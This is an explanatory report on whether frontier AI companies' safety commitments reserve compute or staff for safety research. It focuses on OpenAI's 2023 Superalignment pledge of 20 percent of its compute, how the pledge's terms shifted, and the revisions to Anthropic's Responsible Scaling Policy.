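# Do frontier AI companies' safety commitments fix a share of compute or staff for safety?

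## What a pledge of compute or staff would have to specify

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They train and run these models on huge numbers of specialised chips, and their largest expense is usually compute, the computing power those chips supply over time. Most have made public safety commitments, promising to test their models for dangerous abilities and guard them against theft. Some also promise to work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

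Frontier AI companies' safety commitments almost never fix a share of compute or staff for safety. The companies' published safety policies set out tests and protections but don't specify a budget. The best-known exception is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute.

The value of a compute pledge depends on its terms, which are hard to judge without knowing what else the company wants the chips for.

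### Three uses for the same chips

A frontier company uses compute for capability research, to make models more capable, and for safety research, to make them less likely to cause serious harm. It also uses compute for external inference, which means running finished models for paying customers and other outside users.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of that. By the outlet's estimates, free access to Anthropic's model Claude took at most another $640 million, and training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took at least $5.93 billion. It is unknown how much of that last sum went to safety, and a draft of the filing gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion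 valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

Most research compute goes to exploration. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of that went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to work such as experiments at various scales, synthetic data and basic research. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, final runs accounted for 22.6 and 12.3 percent of spending. Safety experiments are part of this exploratory work. From the outside they look much like capability experiments, since both involve training or running a model and measuring the results.

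Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and customers have consistently wanted more of it than the company had. So an hour of chip time spent on a safety experiment is an hour that a capability team or a paying customer cannot use. According to the draft filing, safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

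Companies can also reassign chips quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company restricted where staff could run its Astra model in August 2026, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Compute for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. The restriction was a safety measure, but most of the compute it freed went to other research on other models, because nothing directs spare compute to safety research by default.

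### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Some companies have since revised theirs.

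Most of the companies' safety commitments start from a threat, such as a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. The company then names a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which that threat calls for stronger protections. Next, testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because a less thorough test would understate the danger. They may also run trials to measure how much the model helps novices. Companies usually test before release, and many also test during training and after release.

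If a model reaches the threshold, the policy calls for protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and limiting what users can get out of the model after release. Nine of the twelve policies also have conditions for stopping a release when the protections are not ready, and eight have conditions for stopping development.

METR's list of common elements has nine entries: thresholds, security for the weights, safeguards on release, two stopping conditions, thorough testing, the timing of tests, oversight, and updates to the policy. It does not include an amount of compute or a number of staff.

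### Promising a result and promising a budget

A resource pledge is a public promise to give a stated amount or share of compute, staff or money to safety or security. It is like a rule that a landlord must spend 5 percent of the rent on fire safety, whereas a safety framework is more like a building rule that a door must hold back fire for an hour.

A commitment to meet a safety standard addresses protection directly, and a company that finds a cheap way to meet it has still kept its word. The standard becomes more demanding as models grow more capable, so nobody has to predict the cost of protection years ahead. Spending is a poor measure of success, since a company could fulfil a generous pledge by running many pointless experiments. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort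 because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips.

A rule that requires protections at a capability threshold works only if somebody knows how to build and test them. For the alignment of very capable models, this is doubtful. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design their own successors. Setting a threshold does not produce the missing research. That research needs staff and compute well before anyone can say what the result will be, whereas a framework requires protections only as the danger becomes apparent. Teams also compete for chips every week. A capability team can point to next quarter's model and a sales team to waiting customers, while a safety team with no fixed budget has to win the argument again each time.

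The budget promise is therefore most useful for open-ended research, where a company can't write a good outcome rule. It adds much less for protections that engineers already know how to build. Doubling a security budget, for example, would achieve little if the company's weights were still stolen.

### Five questions about any pledge

A company that pledges "We will give 20 percent of our compute to safety" would still have to specify what the 20 percent is a share of, over what period it will be measured, what counts as safety, who can check, and what happens if the company misses the target.

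A pledge of a share of compute has to specify the total, because the choice of total can change the size of the pledge several times over. Twenty percent of everything Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 would be about $1.8 billion, while twenty percent of its spending on training, research and internal use alone would be about $1.2 billion. On Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024, twenty percent of spending on research compute was $1 billion, and twenty percent of spending on the final training runs was about $100 million.

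Anthropic's safety share also depends on which total it is measured against. Business Today reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the compute for the AI-driven part of that research. If research takes roughly two thirds of Anthropic's total compute, as it did in the first half of the year, the 6 percent is about 4 percent of the total. Any of these three figures could be reported as the share of compute that Anthropic gives to safety.

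A pledge of compute would have to specify whether the total includes the chips that cloud partners such as Amazon and Microsoft use to sell the company's models. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, notes that a developer may be unable to reassign those chips to research. If the total included them, the company would be promising more than it can deliver from the chips it controls. A pledge would also have to specify whether the share is of staff or compute, because the two can differ in value. Epoch AI lists $72 million for staff and $183 million for research compute at Z.ai in the first half of 2025, so a fifth of the staff spending would have been about $14 million and a fifth of the research compute about $37 million.

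The period matters because compute grows so fast. Anthropic's half-yearly compute bill rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion between 2025 and 2026. If Anthropic had pledged 20 percent of the compute it had in early 2025, and had kept the pledge at the same number of dollars, the pledge would have shrunk to about 5 percent of the bill a year later without being broken. If the share is instead an average "over four years", a company can devote very little compute to safety for three of them.

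What counts as safety is the hardest of the five to settle. For its July week, Anthropic counted work such as alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de la IA* (2026). Plenty of other work is hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. Monitoring overhead, the extra compute used to watch models while they train or work, protects people but isn't research. OpenAI ran Astra-class training experiments between July 20 and August 6, 2026, during its security scare, and intended most of them to test safety and security improvements. Those experiments could reasonably count as safety work or as a routine part of making a training system fit for use.

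Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also address the line between safety and capability work, but their aim is to limit the compute that companies use for capabilities. They want a definition that holds up when companies try to relabel their work, and that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. The same preference suits a safety pledge, because a company benefits from labeling capability work as safety under either a maximum for capability compute or a minimum for safety compute.

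Outsiders can currently do little to check a compute pledge, because companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute. Denain and Wu found stock market filings to be their best source. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish the allocation, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* it announced plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the bookkeeping this would take. A company would log every workload with its chip-hours and details such as the type of work, the user, the model and the data. It would then adjust for the different strengths of different chips, sort the entries into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think that a company under pressure could defeat the basic version, and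 that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be larger than Anthropic's whole safety share in July.

A stopping condition in a safety framework has a built-in penalty, because the company has promised to hold the model back if the protections aren't in place. A pledge of compute has no penalty unless the company adds one. The company could promise to publish any shortfall, make up the missing hours in the next quarter, or delay a training run until the safety teams have had their share. Otherwise, the only penalty for a shortfall is some damage to the company's reputation if someone finds out.

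### Commitments, targets, estimates, reports and duties

People often argue about these promises because they have taken one kind of statement for another. The examples below concern an invented company, Larkfield.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | What a shortfall would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | "We will give at least 10 percent of our research compute to safety research in every quarter of 2027." | One quarter at 9 percent breaks the promise. |
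| Target | "We aim to reach 10 percent by the end of 2027." | Larkfield has missed a goal but broken no promise. |
| Estimate | "We think safety research takes about 10 percent of our research compute." | The guess was wrong, and a better count corrects it. |
| Report | "In March 2027 we gave safety research 10 percent of our research compute." | The statement was false. It never bound Larkfield for April. |
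| Legal duty | A statute requires Larkfield to give 10 percent. | A regulator or a court can act. |

Anthropic's 6 percent figure covers a single week and is based on what the company called conservative estimates. It does not commit Anthropic to any share in other weeks. The company wrote that it would expect its measurements to shift if AI developers coordinated on slowing down.

### When part of the workforce runs on chips

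A pledge of staff used to be simpler to specify than a pledge of compute. A safety team of fifty meant fifty people, however much compute the company used. That is becoming less true because AI models now do a good deal of the research and engineering, and their work uses compute.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* on September 6, 2026, that as of mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human staff's total working time.

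The figure measures how long agents run, and eight hours of running need not equal a day of a skilled person's work. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours' difficulty. People also still set the research priorities. OpenAI counts every member of the research organisation as a researcher, including some who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI's November update, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), gives a newer figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day. The earlier figure was per workday, so the two are not directly comparable. Even so, agent use is clearly growing. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that OpenAI researchers'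 spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

Suppose a company with 100 researchers promises to keep 20 of them on safety. If everyone has the same help from AI agents, safety gets 20 percent of the labour. But if each of the 80 capability researchers has 3.1 agents' worth of help and the safety researchers have none, capability research gets 328 workdays of labour for every 20 that safety gets. This counts an agent's day as equal to a person's, which overstates the agents' contribution. On that count, safety's share of the labour falls below 6 percent even though the company has kept its promise.

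The split is extreme, and in Anthropic's July figures, by contrast, safety had a larger share of AI-driven research compute than of research compute in general. But an outsider could not tell from headcount alone which of the two situations a company was in, so a pledge of staff would now have to state how much agent time comes with each person. Money could serve as a common unit. METR (2026), in work on measuring what AI agents can do, favours monetary values partly because they cover the cost of both labour and experiments. A pledge of compute has also changed, because the same chip-hours can now run an experiment or the agent that designs it. A safety team with plenty of compute and few people is better placed than it would have been in 2023.

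## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team with four years to find a way to control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised the work a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, though many people later forgot that the pledge didn't cover compute it acquired afterward.

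### The wording of July 2023

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening paragraph, the company wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it repeated the promise with the same limit, added a period of four years, and gave the purpose as working out how to align superintelligence.

The pledge applied only to compute "secured to date". Later that month, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) asked Leike whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it acquired more chips. Leike explained that the phrase covered everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had on order. The pledge therefore excluded anything the company would order later. He said that keeping the proportion would depend on how things went, since the team might need less than the 20 percent, or might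 need more and have to ask for it.

The team wanted chips more than people because it hoped to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it at enormous scale. Leike described this as turning compute into alignment. A pledge of staff would have done little for this plan. The team had about 20 people in July 2023, expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year, and was unlikely ever to pass 100.

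Leike also told Filan that OpenAI chose 20 percent because the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious. He thought it plausible that the pledge exceeded all other investments in alignment combined. A much larger share could have led people to ask whether OpenAI would still be able to train leading models, so the company had already weighed the needs of capability research when it chose the figure.

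It was less clear who would get the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. A few weeks later, Leike told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". He said another team that was good at scaling up methods might end up using much of it.

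OpenAI wrote that the new team's work came in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with risks such as misuse and disinformation. A reader in July 2023 had good reason to think that the 20 percent was only for aligning future, much smarter systems, and that the older safety work would continue on a separate budget.

People began almost at once to leave out the qualification that the pledge covered only compute secured so far. Wiblin introduced the interview by telling listeners that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources. One sceptical listener had asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than its investment in alignment. Wiblin added, as others had, that a fifth of the compute secured so far might turn out to be small compared with a fifth of all compute in later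 years. Leike answered that the pledge should be compared with other investments in alignment, not with spending on capabilities. The pledge was much more than a threefold increase over OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment.

### The end of the team

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favor. Staff rebelled, and Altman was back within days. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work at the company, though he did not formally leave until May 2024.

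Leike resigned the same week and gave his reasons publicly on May 17. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. Leike also said the team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get enough compute for crucial research (Gizmodo, 2024).

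OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other work in the company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). In public, the company described the change differently, telling Bloomberg that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". The statement also appears in Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more*. In Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said the integration had begun "weeks ago", which would be before the two leaders left. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models.

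Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike in a joint post, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. In Kahn's account, their approach put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future models, which the Superalignment team had studied.

Closing the superalignment team removed the one group with an obvious claim to the promised compute. OpenAI also had fewer people left who could have used it. By August 2024, nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of AI had left, according to a former researcher's count in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). The closure did not necessarily mean less safety research, however. Several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping the team apart from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a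 problem all along.

### Refused requests for chips

Kahn's article, published on May 21, 2024, four days after Leike's post, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI or both. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

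OpenAI had not set the promised compute aside. The team got its chips through the regular compute budget, which leadership reassessed every quarter, and it received far less than the pledge implied. Between budgets, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects, but leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

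The refusals are stronger evidence against OpenAI than the low total, because the team kept asking for chips and not getting them. Low use alone could have been prudence in the first year, since Leike told Filan in 2023 that the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to spend the compute wisely. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source, the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

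Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, but one said that the team had struggled from the start. The sources also said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence in the company to argue successfully for the team's compute. If so, the team still had to win approval for its compute each quarter despite the pledge.

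One source said nobody ever settled how to calculate the 20 percent. OpenAI never told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and then most of the compute in the fourth. Without an agreed calculation, the team could complain of too little compute but could not show that it was owed a particular amount by a particular date.

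### The letter to senators

On July 22, 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent "of its computing resources" to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating. OpenAI had pledged 20 percent only of the compute it had "secured to date". The senators left out that limit, so they were asking about a larger promise than the one OpenAI had made.

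Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent of its compute for safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. The letter also gave a new explanation, that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not just to one team. OpenAI's answer on the pledge gave no figure for the compute that safety research had received so far. Altman repeated the commitment the next day in a post on X, which Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces.

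The terms of the pledge had changed between July 2023 and August 2024:

| Statement | 20 percent of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | Superintelligence alignment | The next four years |
| Letter to senators, July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | "A multi-year period" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

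Critics accused OpenAI of changing its promise after the fact. They recalled that everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team, and that nobody had suggested otherwise until the team was disbanded.

OpenAI has a fair defence on who was to receive the compute. It wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute, and Leike told Wiblin the same thing before there was a dispute. But the critics are right about what the compute was for. The announcement was about superintelligence alignment and treated the safety of existing products as separate work, while the letter put both under "AI safety".

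That change could involve a great deal of compute. Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's current models was once the job of part of a single team, but that after ChatGPT's success the work had spread across the company and probably involved more than a hundred people. Much of it made ChatGPT a better product. If all of this work counts, OpenAI could fulfil much of the pledge with compute it would have used anyway.

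### The figure of 1 to 2 percent

Nobody had put a number on the team's share until April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In the passage, quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual resources at between 1 and 2 percent of "the company's compute". A researcher on the team added that most of this compute was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. Tech Brew summarised the finding as around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, omitting that this hardware provided most of the compute rather than all of it.

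The 1 to 2 percent is therefore a share of the company's compute, whereas the pledge was a share of the compute secured by July 2023. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the company's compute included the chips that ran ChatGPT for customers. If it did, and if those chips were half of the total, the team had 2 to 4 percent of the rest. The difference in totals can't explain the shortfall, though. For even 2 percent of the company's compute to meet the pledge, OpenAI would have needed ten times as much compute during the team's ten months as it had secured at the start, and that earlier figure already included its orders.

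The age of the chips also matters. Older chips do less work per hour, so 20 percent of a company's chips can provide less than 20 percent of its computing power. Researchers on the team believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

According to the same passage, when Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If this account is accurate, one of OpenAI's most senior executives had dismissed the pledge as unrealistic before the company assured senators that it was upholding it. Leike told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Farrow and Marantz valued the promised compute at potentially more than $1 billion, which would put all the compute OpenAI had secured at more than $5 billion.

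All of these numbers come from people on or close to the team, who had reason to feel wronged, and the New Yorker's four sources may overlap with Fortune's six. But Leike complained about compute under his own name, and OpenAI has not published a different figure, so it is reasonable to accept that the team received a few percent at most.

Altman's general explanation for the departures of safety researchers is that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports from his New Yorker interview. He also said of changing commitments more broadly that some people want a leader who never changes course, but that things in AI change extremely quickly. A fixed share is meant to protect safety research from such changes.

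### What each reading would require

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads it, and the readings differ widely. An invented company can illustrate the differences. Its chips provide 100 units of compute in the first year, and its capacity triples each year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700 units, for a total of 4,000 over four years. At the start, when it has no chips on order, it promises to use 20 percent of the compute it has "secured to date" for safety over the four years.

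"Compute" could mean a set of chips or a quantity of work. If the company promised a fifth of its chips, safety work gets 20 units every year, or 80 over the four years. If it promised a fifth of one year's work, safety work gets 20 units in total, which the company may spread over the four years however it likes. A reader who forgets the words "secured to date" will expect a fifth of whatever the company is running, which comes to 800 units.

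| Reading | Units for safety in years 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Total | Share of 4,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the original chips, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 2 percent |
| A fifth of the first year's compute, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0.5 percent |
| The same amount, mostly at the end | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 20 | 0.5 percent |
| A fifth of running capacity | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 800 | 20 percent |

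The largest total is forty times the smallest, and every one of these readings has a "20 percent" in it.

Suppose safety research receives 2 units in the first year, or 2 percent of the company's capacity, the top of the range in the New Yorker's report. If the company owed 20 units a year, it has already badly broken its promise. If it owed 5 units a year, it is behind but can catch up. If it was free to leave most of the compute until the end, it is on schedule.

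A company that grows this fast can also catch up later with a small share of its compute. After three years at 2 units a year, it still owes 14 of its 20 units, but that is only about 0.5 percent of its capacity in the fourth year, or about two days' worth of compute. By then, the researchers would have lost three years, most of the time OpenAI had given itself to solve the problem.

Leike's definition included chips on order, so the real pledge was probably larger than a count of OpenAI's working chips in July 2023 would suggest. Suppose that when the company made the promise, it had also ordered chips that would provide another 100 units a year from the second year. Its secured chips would then provide 700 units over the four years, and a fifth of that is 140 units, or 3.5 percent of the total. If OpenAI's compute grew anything like this fast, the pledge would still have been far below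 20 percent of everything the company went on to use.

A broader definition of safety makes the promise easier to keep. If the company already uses 6 percent of its capacity to make its existing products safer, that work takes 6 units in the first year and 18 in the second, or 24 in all. If this work counts, the company delivers its 20 units before the end of the second year without giving any compute to the research the promise was meant to support.

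The wording of the announcement and Leike's answer to Filan rule out reading the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's running capacity. Altman's August 2024 post, taken literally, comes close to promising that, but he presented it as a reminder of the 2023 pledge. The most natural reading seems to be a fifth of the original chips for four years, since chips are what a company has access to or orders. On that reading, the team's accounts suggest that OpenAI broke its promise, unless other teams were using large amounts of compute for superintelligence alignment. None of the reports gives a figure for what other teams used.

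On the most lenient reading, nobody can show a breach before the four years end in July 2027, and any compute that OpenAI moved to safety in 2026 would count towards the total. OpenAI may therefore be able to argue that it has not broken the pledge's literal wording. Its treatment of the pledge is much harder to defend, since by every account from the team, the pledge had almost no effect on how leadership allocated chips.

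### The pledge against the five questions

OpenAI was clearest about what the 20 percent was a share of. The compute "secured to date" is a definite total, and Leike defined the phrase in two interviews. But the announcement didn't include the definition. OpenAI also never published the total in chips, chip-hours or dollars, so even an outsider who understood the phrase couldn't work out how much compute the company owed.

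The pledge set a four-year deadline but no schedule, and its wording did not require OpenAI to provide any of the compute in the first year. Four years is a long time in a field where OpenAI itself reset its compute budgets every quarter.

OpenAI's description of what counted as safety was fairly specific in 2023 and loose in 2024. It may have become looser since. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and a promise that covered safety-adjacent projects would exclude very little.

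Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it was keeping its pledge, and the team inside had no agreed measure for checking. The people who knew the most also had a financial reason to stay quiet. Kahn reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements under which it could take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had been unaware of the provision, that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's shares, and that the company was correcting its exit paperwork. While the agreements stood, the public depended on anonymous sources to learn whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge.

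OpenAI attached no consequence to a shortfall in the pledged compute. It was more careful about the team's research goal. A footnote to the announcement defined success as providing evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community, and Leike told Filan that the team would have to tell the public if it missed the four-year goal. OpenAI made no similar promise about the compute. The pledge appeared in a blog post, outside any safety framework such as the company's later Preparedness Framework, so a shortfall did not delay any model. If OpenAI had set a quarterly minimum and required itself to publish the result, Leike could have pointed to a breach by October 2023, while the team still existed.

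## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its safety roadmap

Anthropic has never made a pledge like OpenAI's 20 percent in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The closest it came was an estimate that one of its security standards would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. The estimate was in the policy from October 2024 until February 2026, when Anthropic removed it in a rewrite.

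The policy has always relied mainly on conditions for stopping. In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic loosened those conditions and began publishing dated safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. None of the goals includes an amount of staff or compute.

### Money for a pause and compute for tests

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Each level required its own protections, and Anthropic committed to pause training more capable models whenever it could not provide the protections those models required.

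A pause would be expensive, so the company also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". This was a commitment about resources, but Anthropic named no sum and no length of pause, so nobody could have checked whether its finances were ready for one. Anthropic had dropped the promise by October 2024. It still promised to develop and rehearse procedures for pausing training, which would prepare staff for a pause without funding it.

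Keeping the original promise would be much harder now. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms that thezvi reproduces, mentions deals for $500 billion in compute. Even if such deals are ordinary business, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes, a company with obligations that large probably needs a steady supply of new models to pay for them.

The 2023 policy also included some compute figures, but these guided how thoroughly to test models and did not reserve any compute for safety. A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous abilities, or if further work could bring them out for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. For tests of whether a model could act on its own, Anthropic capped running costs at roughly $1,000 per attempt, about the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. Ten attempts at each of the five sample tasks would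 have cost at most about $50,000.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the 1 percent figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from real attackers, because it had found that specific methods can go out of date. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Hiring more testers would also have addressed the problem, but the policy did not fix the size of the testing team.

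### The estimate for security staff

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced an estimate of the staff needed to meet its ASL-3 security standard. The standard required the company to show that it was highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal a model's weights, including criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies. It did not have to protect against governments that specifically targeted it. One requirement was to invest "sufficient resources in security", which Anthropic expected to take "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work".

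The word "expect" makes this an estimate. Anthropic was bound to invest enough to meet the standard, and it guessed that 5 to 10 percent of its employees would be enough. It could have met the standard with 4 percent without breaking any promise. If it had put 10 percent of its employees on security and a criminal group could still have stolen the weights easily, it would have failed the standard and had to use interim protections or, if those were inadequate, delete the weights. That is a far heavier penalty than OpenAI attached to its compute pledge, but it depended on the quality of the security, not the number of people working on it.

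The estimate would have made a poor pledge anyway. In a company of 2,000, it comes to between 100 and 200 people, and "security-adjacent" could cover many engineers the company would have employed regardless, such as those who manage employees' laptops or maintain the cloud systems. It also covered only security. Anthropic gave no similar estimate for alignment research or for testing dangerous capabilities, where the amount of work is harder to predict.

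The March and May 2025 revisions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* both repeated the staffing estimate word for word, but the May revision narrowed the standard. The earlier text had excluded only theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The May revision excluded theft by any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic did not lower its staffing estimate in response, which suggests that the estimate was always rough.

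The sentence containing the estimate is missing from version 3.0 of February 2026 and from version 3.4 of July 2026, and the policy's changelog does not mention the removal. The estimate was part of a list of specific controls for future models. Anthropic probably removed it because, according to its general explanation for the rewrite, it had come to regard such lists as "overly rigid". Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so it presumably needs at least as many security staff as before.

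The policy has kept one general provision on resources since 2024. It requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for putting the policy into practice, to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources". The officer also approves decisions about developing and releasing models, and so has more leverage than OpenAI's Superalignment team had when executives refused its requests for chips. But the officer has no agreed figure to cite when another team wants the same compute.

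### What version 3 changed

Before 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In 2023 it wrote that danger from other companies' models would not excuse danger from its own, since that reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom. But a footnote in the 2024 policy said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

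Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now gives competitors' behaviour a central role. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding recommendations include making a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, and the company now says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

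Anthropic's reason is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. The company that paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could be less safe as a result. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

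Version 3 does contain promises to delay, but they depend on the competition:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
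| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically sped up AI progress.

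Suppose Anthropic builds such a model and a careless competitor is two months behind. The first promise does not apply because the competitor will soon have a similar model, and the second does not apply because one competitor has weak protections. The third applies only if somebody has a better protection to copy, and even then it does not require a delay. Anthropic has therefore made no promise to delay in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is likely to be strongest. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether any of these situations applies.

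Calvin accuses Anthropic of abandoning, in version 3, its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. This is largely accurate as a description of the text. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and the July revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the promises do not cover. However, being free to pause does not commit Anthropic to pausing, and any company has the same freedom without a policy.

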